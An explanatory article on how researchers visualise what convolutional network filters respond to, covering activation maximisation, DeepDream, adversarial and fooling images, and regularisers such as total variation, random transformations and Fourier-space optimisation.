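# Feature visualisation and image patches: how researchers find out what convolutional filters respond to

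## How convolutional filters respond to images

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mainly for images, that passes a picture through many layers of small numerical filters and produces a score for each thing the picture might show. A training procedure adjusts the filters over a very large number of examples until the scores are right. Programmers don't write the filters by hand because, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) points out, they would hardly know how to start describing what all photographs of cats have in common. Researchers use feature visualisation and image-patch methods to find out what the trained filters respond to. Feature visualisation constructs an artificial image that makes a chosen filter respond strongly. Patch methods cut out the pieces of real photographs that activate a filter or contribute to a decision.

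### A single filter

A filter (textbooks often say "kernel") is a small grid of numbers called weights. Take this 3×3 filter:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

The network lays the grid over a 3×3 patch of a greyscale image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white. If the patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, the right-hand column contributes 1 + 1 + 1 and the left-hand column contributes nothing, so the patch scores 3. The reversed edge scores −3, and a horizontal edge scores 0. A flat patch also scores 0 at any brightness, because the outer columns cancel. A faint vertical edge, from 0 to 0.5, scores 1.5, so a middling score can mean either a weak version of the right pattern or a poor match.

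Most of these networks then apply a rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces x with max(x, 0). The 3 stays a 3 and the −3 becomes 0. The number that comes out is the activation. After the ReLU a reversed edge and a blank wall look identical to the rest of the network, although their sums were different. (Real filters also carry a bias, a constant that the layer adds to the sum before the ReLU.)

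The filter then slides along and repeats the calculation at every position. If every row of the image is 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, every row of the output is 0 0 3 3 0 0, which is two numbers shorter because the filter has to fit inside the image. The map of activations from one filter is called a channel, and each position in it is a neuron. All the neurons in a channel share the same weights and differ only in the patch they cover. "Unit" is the general word for whatever a researcher is trying to explain, whether one neuron or a whole channel.

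Training can find such weights without a definition of an edge. The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates this with a two-pixel edge filter whose hand-written weights are 1 and −1. A second filter started with random weights and was trained using only an image and the hand-written filter's output for that image. After ten rounds of adjustment, its weights were about 1.04 and −0.93.

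A layer is a set of filters that all read the same input, followed by the ReLU. Many layers add max pooling, which shrinks the map by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*). A filter in the first layer of a colour network has three grids of weights, one each for red, green and blue, and sums the results across all three. A filter in a later layer has one grid for every channel it reads, so a 3×3 filter that reads 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights.

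### ImageNet and InceptionV1

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. It held over 3 million images that year, while the earlier datasets listed in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) held tens of thousands. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that a network "trained on ImageNet" has usually trained only on the part used for a 2012 competition. That part has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

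Much of the work on feature visualisation used InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced this network as GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* and won that year's ImageNet competition with an ensemble of seven such networks. The ensemble ranked the right class among its top five for all but 6.67% of the test images. InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights, most of them inside nine "Inception modules", which run 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side and stack the resulting channels. Researchers label the modules mixed3a to mixed5b.

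The first layer of Inception V1 has 64 filters, each 7×7 pixels, which turn a 224×224 image into 64 channels of 112×112 neurons. Because this one layer has about 800,000 neurons, researchers often study whole channels instead of single neurons. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* still counts over 5,000 channels in the network's nine modules.

### How much of the image a neuron covers

The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the input image that can affect its activation. In the first layer of a network of 3×3 filters, it is 3 pixels wide. A neuron in the second layer takes input from a 3×3 block of first-layer neurons, whose receptive fields overlap and together span 5 pixels. A third layer increases the width to 7. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) uses stacks of 3×3 layers because three of them cover the same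 area as one 7×7 layer, with fewer weights and two more ReLUs.

The receptive field grows faster when a layer skips positions. The stride is how far the filter moves at each step, so a filter with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the general rule that a layer with filters k pixels wide adds (k − 1) times the product of all earlier strides to the field's width. In three layers with filters 3 pixels wide, a stride of 2 in the first layer gives widths of 3, 7 and 11. If the second layer also has a stride of 2, the widths are 3, 7 and 15.

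The rule gives a receptive field 7 pixels wide after InceptionV1's first layer, 19 after the next full convolution and 59 for the 5×5 filters in the first Inception module, using the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. Araujo and colleagues compute a width of 699 pixels for the final layer of Inception v2, a successor, which is far wider than a 224-pixel image. The receptive field is only an outer limit on which pixels can affect a neuron. Pixels near its centre influence the activation more than pixels at its edge because they are connected to the neuron by more paths.

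### Logits and the input gradient

The last layer of InceptionV1 produces 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If there were only two classes, with logits 3 and 1, the first would have a probability of about 88%. Lowering the second logit to −1 would raise the first class's probability to 98%, even though its own logit had not changed. Researchers who want to know what counts as evidence for a class therefore often study its logit rather than its probability.

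Every method that synthesises an image for a unit also needs the input gradient. For each pixel value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the unit's activation would change if that value rose very slightly while the others stayed the same. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so its gradient has the same number of entries and can be laid out as an image.

While the activation of the edge filter above is positive, the gradient is the filter's own weights. Brightening a pixel in the right-hand column by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.01, brightening one in the left-hand column lowers it by 0.01, and brightening one in the middle column has no effect. Over a reversed edge, the sum is −3 and the ReLU outputs 0. No tiny change to the pixels can lift the sum above zero, so the gradient is 0 for every pixel and doesn't show how to excite the neuron.

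In a deep network, the slopes depend on the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the gradient of a class score S at an image I₀, w = ∂S/∂I, to approximate the score near that image as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) ≈ w·I + b. The approximation holds only near I₀ because a large enough change to the image switches some ReLUs on or off, which changes the slopes.

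Finding the slopes takes little computation, because backpropagation, which is also used in training, calculates them all in one backward pass through the layers. Whereas training adjusts the weights and leaves the images fixed, researchers synthesise an image by fixing the weights and adjusting the pixels in small steps, in the direction given by the gradient.

### Why readable weights do not explain the network

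People call such a network a black box. Researchers can observe every weight, activation and gradient in it, but they lack an account of what those numbers represent. InceptionV1 has about 6.8 million parameters, according to the counts that Szegedy and colleagues give, and anyone with a copy of the trained network can print them all. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that neuroscientists would very much like this kind of access to a brain. The paper compares the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which are complete and exact but have no variable names.

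The first layer is the exception because its filters take red, green and blue values as input, so a researcher can rescale a filter's weights and display them as a small colour picture. The 3×3 filter above would appear as a dark column, a grey one and a bright one, which resembles the edge it detects. A university lecture by Farhadi and Pratt (2026) shows first-layer filters from several networks this way, including 11×11 filters from AlexNet, the type of network that won the 2012 competition, and 7×7 filters from later designs.

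Zeiler and Fergus used these pictures to improve AlexNet. They saw that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the first layer's stride of 4 left artefacts in the second layer. They shrank the filters to 7×7 and cut the stride to 2, and the network classified images more accurately.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that InceptionV1's first-layer pictures mostly show either colour contrasts or Gabor filters, which are short striped patterns that respond to edges at one angle. Nearly every Gabor filter is paired with its negative, and the worked example suggests why. The edge filter gives −3 for a reversed edge, which the ReLU sets to zero, but a second filter with all the signs flipped gives 3 for the same edge. A second-layer unit that adds the two activations responds to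 the edge whichever side is dark, and Olah and colleagues found such units in InceptionV1's second layer.

That second-layer unit already shows why displaying weights stops working. In the toy version its weights are two positive numbers, and recognising that they mean "an edge of either polarity" requires knowing what the two inputs detect. A typical deeper filter reads dozens or hundreds of channels. Three channels can be shown as a colour picture because they represent red, green and blue, but there is no comparable way to display 64 channels that each hold the output of some other filter. One unit in mixed3a has large weights that are almost all negative, which are hard to interpret on their own. Olah and colleagues could interpret the unit as a detector of black-and-white regions because they had already worked out that the channels it subtracts respond to colour.

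Researchers can still compress the many input channels into three and display the result. Voss and colleagues do this for a later layer of InceptionV1 and get orderly spatial patterns. They regard the pictures as a check that the filters have learned some structure, but say the pictures reveal little about what the weights do in the larger network. To interpret a deep filter, a researcher has to relate it to pixels in another way, either by synthesising an image for it or by looking at real images that excite it.

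### Two questions about a unit

The question "What is this network responding to?" can be about what a unit responds to across all the images it might receive, or about what in one particular image drove the network's output. For the edge filter, the general answer is "vertical edges with the bright side on the right". For a photograph of a white mug against a dark wall, the answer might be "the left-hand side of the mug".

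In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of a class score with respect to an image's pixels in two ways. To visualise the network's general representation of a class, they started from a blank image and changed its pixels to raise the class score. To explain a single classification, they took the gradient at one photograph and drew it as a heatmap of the pixels to which the score was most sensitive.

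Even within a single picture, the feature that most strongly activates a channel may not be the one that matters most to the classification. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how the network's response changed. The channel with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer was reacting to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. Someone who correctly identified that channel as a text detector would have been wrong to conclude that it was the reason for the classification.

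## Finding the image that excites a filter most

To learn what a unit responds to in general, a researcher can search for the image that excites it most. There are too many possible images to try them all, but a computer can follow the input gradient, changing an image in thousands of small steps. This search is called feature visualisation or activation maximisation.

### The definition and the procedure

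Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The weights stay fixed. The search is for the image

x* = argmax a(x)

where "argmax" means the x at which a(x) is largest, not the largest value itself. A program starts from some image and repeatedly replaces x with

x + η∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) is the input gradient and η (the Greek letter eta) is a small positive number, the step size. In full, the procedure is:

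1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a unit, which fixes the number a(x) to maximise.
3. Start from an image of random noise.
4. Run the image through the network to get a(x).
5. Run backpropagation to get the gradient of a(x) for every pixel value.
6. Add η times the gradient to the image.
7. If the pixel values have grown past a set limit, scale or clip them back.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the activation stops rising or a fixed number of steps has passed, then display the image.

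Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps for each picture in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), while Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

The gradient shows only how small changes to the current image would affect the filter's activation, so the search can stop at an image that no small change improves, even if a very different image would activate the filter more strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They ran the search from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation.

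A search can also fail to start, because the gradient is 0 wherever the unit's ReLU outputs 0. One remedy is to maximise the sum that enters the ReLU, which still has a slope when the output is flat. (Erhan and colleagues also maximised the incoming sum, although their units used a different function from the ReLU.)

### A unit with two weights

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Without a limit on the pixels, there is no best image, because doubling both values doubles the activation.

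One possible limit is that the input's length, √(x₁² + x₂²), must be at most 1. Then (1, 0) scores 3 and (0, 1) scores 4. The best input is (0.6, 0.8), which scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. This input is the weights divided by their length, √(9 + 16) = 5. If gradient ascent starts at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1 and shrinks the input back to length 1 after each step, the activation rises from 3 to 4.04, 4.56 and 4.80, and approaches 5.

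The image that excites the filter most is therefore a picture of its weights. Erhan and colleagues point out that this holds for any first-layer unit that computes a weighted sum, so for these units, searching for the image shows nothing more than displaying the weights directly. The search becomes useful in later layers.

The best input depends on how we limit the pixel values. If each pixel can take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the best input is (1, 1), which scores 7. If the weights were (3, 0.01), the best input would still be (1, 1), although the second pixel would contribute only 0.01 of the total score of 3.01. Under the length limit, the second pixel would be about 0.003. With separate limits, every pixel with a positive weight gets full brightness, however small the weight, so the picture overstates the filter's weak preferences.

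Optimising an image for the 3×3 edge filter, with pixel values limited to between 0 and 1, turns the image's left column black and its right column white. The filter's middle weights are zero, so the gradient for the image's middle column is also zero, and those three pixels keep their random starting values. Someone looking at the result could mistake them for part of the pattern.

Erhan and colleagues tried restricting pixels to the range from 0 to 1 for a network trained on handwritten digits and got worse results. They instead rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the training images.

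### Choosing what to maximise

The same procedure works for any number that the network computes from the image. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices. In this table, a(i, j, c) is the activation at row i and column j of channel c, and S is a logit.

| Objective | Number to maximise | What the picture is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | a(i, j, c) | One filter at one position |
| Channel | Sum of a(i, j, c) over all positions | One filter at any position |
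| Layer (DeepDream) | Sum of a(i, j, c)² over all positions and channels | Whatever a whole layer detects in an image |
| Class logit | S for the class | Evidence for a class |
| Class probability | Softmax of the logits | Evidence for a class relative to the others |

Optimising for a single neuron changes only the pixels inside its receptive field, since the gradient is zero everywhere else. With the channel objective, every position contributes to the total, so copies of a pattern can fill the whole image. *Feature Visualization* used the channel objective for most of its pictures.

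Researchers who want a picture of a class usually maximise its logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the other classes' logits fall, without the image looking any more like the class. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits for this reason. They also tried maximising probabilities, but the resulting images were less visually prominent.

*Feature Visualization* likewise reports better images from logits but suggests that the probability may just be harder to optimise. The survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, gives the gradient, which makes the difficulty visible. For a class k with probability p_k, it is

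∂p_k/∂x = p_k (∂S_k/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂S_j/∂x)

The p_k in front multiplies the bracket, so at a starting image where p_k is 0.001, it shrinks the gradient a thousandfold. When p_k is close to 1, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel, so the gradient is again close to zero.

Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor in front but still rewards an image for suppressing other classes. The survey reports that the logarithm works well, which supports the view that optimisation was the problem. However, those searches also used a learned model to keep the images natural-looking, which could explain the quality of the results. *Feature Visualization* reports that a similar reformulation gave no improvement over the plain probability.

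An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well, because the animals look alike. Maximising one logit therefore doesn't show how the network tells them apart. That requires an objective that includes both, such as the hartebeest logit minus the impala logit.

### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

In their 2009 work, Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on 28×28 images of digits or 12×12 patches of natural images. For a given third-layer unit, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Some patterns resembled digits and others corners. The researchers also tested each finished pattern on the other units in the layer and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. On patches of 20×20 pixels, the searches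 no longer led to a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that larger images were too varied for one simple picture to represent a unit in the higher layers.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet. The network had learned from labelled images, so they already knew which class each output unit stood for. They replaced the hard limit on length with a penalty and maximised S(I) − λ‖I‖², where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the penalty's strength. For the two-weight unit, the best input under this penalty is (3, 4) divided by 2λ, which is again a picture of the weights, with λ controlling its contrast. The pictures they produced from the network were somewhat recognisable and often combined several aspects of a class in one image.

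Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, extended the method to units on every layer of an AlexNet-type network. After each gradient step, they applied an operation such as a slight blur to make the image more natural. Their software showed the synthesised images beside the unit's live response to webcam video. One channel in the fifth convolutional layer responded to human, cat and lion faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

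The method became widely known in June 2015, when three Google employees published the work later called DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer instead of a unit, and amplified whatever that layer had detected. If a cloud looked a little like a bird, the first steps made it look more like one. This strengthened the layer's response to birds, so the next steps made the cloud more birdlike still. Amplifying lower layers added strokes and ornaments, and amplifying higher layers added whole animals and buildings.

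Squaring the activations in the layer objective helps to explain this feedback. The gradient of a² is 2a∇a, so a neuron with an activation of 10 gets ten times the weight of one with an activation of 1. Small accidental resemblances in the photograph therefore determine what appears.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also used class pictures to check what a network had learned. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. Measuring accuracy on similar photographs wouldn't have revealed this, because those photographs had arms in them too.

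Researchers have since applied the method beyond convolutional filters. Zhu and Cangelosi apply it to a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and combines them without convolutions. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary.

### Why deep units produce noise

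On a deep unit, the plain method usually fails to produce an interpretable image. The activation climbs very high, but the image looks like static. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a search for "bell pepper" produced an image that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one. Yosinski and colleagues describe such images as collections of "hacks", such as extreme pixel values, repeated motifs with no overall structure, and high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* reports that a long enough search also brings out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates. The problem persists in newer networks, where *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that naive optimisation still often produces high-frequency artefacts.

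Part of the cause lies in how these networks shrink an image on its way through the layers. Consider a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time. No two of its positions overlap, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) takes a perfectly uniform image, adds up all the filter's outputs and computes the gradient of the total. The filter repeats across the image:

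```
1  1  1  1
1 -1  1 -1
1  1  1  1
1 -1  1 -1
```

Each step of gradient ascent adds this grid to the image, whatever the image shows. A 1×1 filter with a stride of 2 is a more extreme case. It reads only one pixel in four, so the other three get no gradient, as *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out. Filters with overlapping positions can also leave a grid. If a filter 3 pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, it covers the pixels alternately once and twice, so even a filter whose weights are all 1 gives a gradient of 1, 2, 1, 2.

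Max pooling has a similar effect. In a 2×2 neighbourhood, the whole gradient goes back to the neuron with the largest activation, and the other three get zero. Average pooling would give each of the four neurons a quarter of the gradient.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect in ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer classifier. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling operation, even in an untrained copy of the network, so the pattern comes at least partly from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect. The researchers were studying heatmaps of single photographs, but feature visualisation uses the same gradient. They also found that a gradient with its high frequencies removed predicted the effect of small image changes nearly as well as the full gradient,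 which suggests that much of the visible noise has little to do with how the network behaves.

Yosinski and colleagues proposed another cause of the noise. Natural images contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency content. In their measurements, the five first-layer edge filters tuned to the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90 on natural images, against 5.4 for the five tuned to the highest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds of information may need much larger weights on the weaker high-frequency signals. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights, so the gradient favours fine detail. They present this as a tentative explanation, and *Feature Visualization* says that the noise is still not fully understood.

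### Adversarial examples

The same search gives a different result if it starts from a photograph and keeps every change small. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as dataset examples with small but deliberately worst-case changes that make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the best-known case, a network labels a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after a change too small for people to notice.

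Zhu and Cangelosi use 30 steps of activation maximisation to raise the logit of a wrong class, changing no pixel by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of ResNet50 then classifies an altered image of a ladybird as a monarch butterfly.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the main cause is that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear unit, many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a unit takes all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image as input, with weights of 1 or −1. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by 1,505, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 4. As in the two-pixel example with separate limits, the largest increase comes from changing each pixel as much as allowed, so the resulting picture mainly shows the signs of the weights.

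A network can be vulnerable to such changes and still classify ordinary photographs well. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early report of adversarial examples in deep networks, suggests that these examples are extremely improbable, and so almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it. Adding random noise to a photograph will rarely produce one, but gradient ascent moves straight towards them. Unconstrained feature visualisation can do the same, and it does not have to stay close to a photograph.

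### Images that fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested how much a network's confident labels can differ from what people see. They used AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and had hoped to generate recognisable images.

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, it replaces it.

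The researchers ran the experiment with two ways of storing an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel was a separate number that started at a random value. In the indirect encoding, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. People had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognisable pictures by selecting images by hand.

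| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Hardly any of the images looked like the class the network assigned to them. In most classes, the direct encoding failed to produce images that AlexNet classified with high confidence, but in 45 of the 1,000 it produced images resembling television static that scored at least 99%. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly, and the indirectly encoded images scored about as high as the latter. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence, so the result didn't depend on the evolutionary algorithm.

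Many of the indirectly encoded "unrecognisable" images contained something characteristic of the class, such as red stitching on white for the "baseball" and orange against blue for the "starfish". A person who knew the label could often see the connection. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it was adding up local details regardless of whether they formed a plausible object.

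The images also partly carried over to other networks. A second AlexNet, trained from different random weights, gave the same top label to about 64% of them. AlexNet agreed with InceptionV1 on about 21% of the images evolved for InceptionV1, compared with around 0.1% expected by chance. The images therefore get their labels partly from features that separately trained networks share and partly from peculiarities of the network they were made for.

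Nguyen and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by adding 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as a 1,001st class and training a new AlexNet. The median confidence for newly evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, evolved through human selection, into the fooling class, so it had learned to recognise the style of the encoding. Fifteen rounds of retraining didn't help LeNet, and its median confidence in the last round was still 99.15%.

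Their explanation is that a classifier only has to divide the space of images among its classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" can extend far beyond images that resemble photographs of starfish, and its confidence can be highest far from the boundary with other classes. Training on photographs does little to lower the network's scores for images so unlike them.

Models other than classifiers can also respond strongly to unnatural images. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised images for a model that predicts brain activity from video. For a brain region that responds to faces, their best greyscale image had a predicted activation of 0.339, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The synthesised images contained eye-like and nose-like shapes, so they were still meaningful even though the best one's predicted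 activation was about four times the photograph's. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the search added a high-frequency texture over the face and raised the activation only to 0.343.

Researchers thus can't judge from a high activation whether a synthesised image is informative, so most later work restricts which images the search may produce. Mordvintsev and colleagues had already found that starting from noise and maximising the score for the class "banana" worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

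## Making synthesised images look natural

A regulariser is a penalty or constraint that steers the search away from noise. In its simplest form it is a number R(x) that is large for unnatural images, and the program maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

instead of the activation a(x) alone. The weight λ sets how much activation the search gives up for a more natural image. The penalty on squared pixel values that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013 is a regulariser of this kind.

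An image prior is an assumption, written as a probability distribution p(x), about which images are likely before we consider the unit. Every penalty implies a prior, because maximising a(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as maximising exp(a(x)) times exp(−λR(x)), and the second factor works as a prior under which heavily penalised images are improbable. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret the squared-pixel penalty as a bell curve centred on the average image. Under the same interpretation, searching without a regulariser assumes that all images, including static, are equally likely.

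*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods by how strongly they constrain the image. At one end, an unrestricted search mostly produces high-frequency noise. Smoothness penalties and random transformations restrict the search a little, and models trained on photographs restrict it a lot. At the other end, the researcher searches a collection of real photographs instead of synthesising an image.

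### Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row it is

TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|

and for a whole image the sum includes vertical neighbours too. Mahendran and Vedaldi brought this penalty into the field with *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014).

Suppose a unit has an activation of 2.0 for the row 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1.8 for the row 0, 0, 1, 1. The alternating row has a variation of 3 and the smoother row has a variation of 1. With λ = 0.2, the alternating row scores 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the smoother row scores 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which is higher despite its lower activation. With λ below 0.1, the alternating row would score higher. With λ = 1, a uniform grey row with an activation of 1.0 would score higher than both. The picture therefore depends on λ, which the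 researcher chooses, usually by looking at the results.

Total variation favours flat patches with abrupt boundaries, which can look like artefacts. Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced this effect by raising the differences to a power β greater than 1. A single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty for any β. The same rise in three equal steps adds 1 when β = 1 but only 1/3 when β = 2, so the search spreads changes over several pixels and the image loses some sharpness.

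Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. The update becomes

x ← r(x) + η∇a(x)

where r is the blur. Take a blur that gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It turns a long row of alternating 0s and 1s into a uniform 0.5 in one step, while the edge 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 and remains visible.

Repeated blurring also weakens edges, which is a problem if the unit detects edges or fine textures. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. Some researchers blur the gradient instead of the image, so fine detail can still build up, but only where successive gradients consistently reinforce it.

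These methods make small regions look more natural but do little for the image as a whole. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes images for the class "bell pepper" that contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local signs of a pepper, such as shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the overall shape, but a search that changes pixels separately can raise the activation more easily by adding another piece than by assembling a whole pepper. Researchers can't tell from the images alone which explanation is right. Starting the search from an average of real photographs, or concentrating the changes near the centre, made the images somewhat more coherent.

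### Shifting, rotating and rescaling

Another way to suppress noise is to require that the image still activates the unit after small random changes. If τ is a random shift, rotation or change of scale, the program maximises the average activation over many such changes:

maximise E[a(τ(x))]

In practice it draws a new τ at each step, applies it to the image and follows the gradient for the transformed version.

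A unit with weights −1, 1, −1, 1 gives a sum of 2 for the row 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one pixel the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the sum is −2. The average over the two positions is zero, so adding the pattern does not help the search. A shift affects a broad edge much less. For a unit with four weights of −1 followed by four of 1, the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 4, and moving the edge one pixel to the left still gives 3.

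*Feature Visualization* reports that even slight transformations are very effective, particularly alongside a method that limits high frequencies. Using them assumes that a unit does not depend on exact position or angle. If it does, averaging over shifts and rotations will hide that dependence.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light and dark to patterns that alternate at every pixel. An image and its list of waves contain the same information, so a program can adjust the strengths of the waves and convert the result back into pixels before running the network.

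Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, but the wave strengths are much closer to independent of each other, provided that the relationship between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. Because low frequencies dominate in photographs, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also rescaled the waves so that each frequency has about equal energy. The image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z holds the numbers that the program adjusts, w holds larger weights for lower frequencies, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and F⁻¹ converts waves to pixels.

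The rescaling changes the direction of steepest ascent. If a wave has weight w, its slope with respect to z is w times larger, and each change in z moves the wave w times as far. Under plain gradient ascent, a low-frequency wave with a weight of 10 therefore moves 100 times as far per step as a high-frequency wave with a weight of 1 and the same original slope, so broad shapes develop first. The method treats colour similarly. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the program measures that correlation in the training images and adjusts three uncorrelated combinations of the colours instead.

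Mathematicians call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. It rules out no images and leaves every peak of the activation where it was, so it is not strictly a penalty, but it can change which peak the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also regularises it. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving for as long as the researchers ran it, which suggests that it was merely slow. But preconditioning still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser was switched off.

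The full 2017 recipe uses 2,560 steps in this colour-decorrelated Fourier space. It uses Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number, with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program applies these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
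4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

### Deeper networks and transformers

The recipe worked well on InceptionV1 but much less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. They didn't see this excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG. They suggest that boosting the low frequencies is no longer enough in very deep models, because high frequencies eventually appear no matter how many transformations the program applies.

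Their method, MACO, turns the preference for low frequencies into a fixed rule. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Sliding a photograph sideways, with the part that leaves one edge reappearing at the other, changes only the phases. Experiments on human vision had also shown that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore sets every magnitude r to its average over ImageNet and adjusts only the phases φ:

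maximise over φ: E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))]

The search can rearrange the waves but can't strengthen the high frequencies. It has half as many numbers to adjust and needs no penalty weight. Fel and colleagues ran it for 256 steps, and the only transformations were added noise and random crops that covered a quarter of the image on average.

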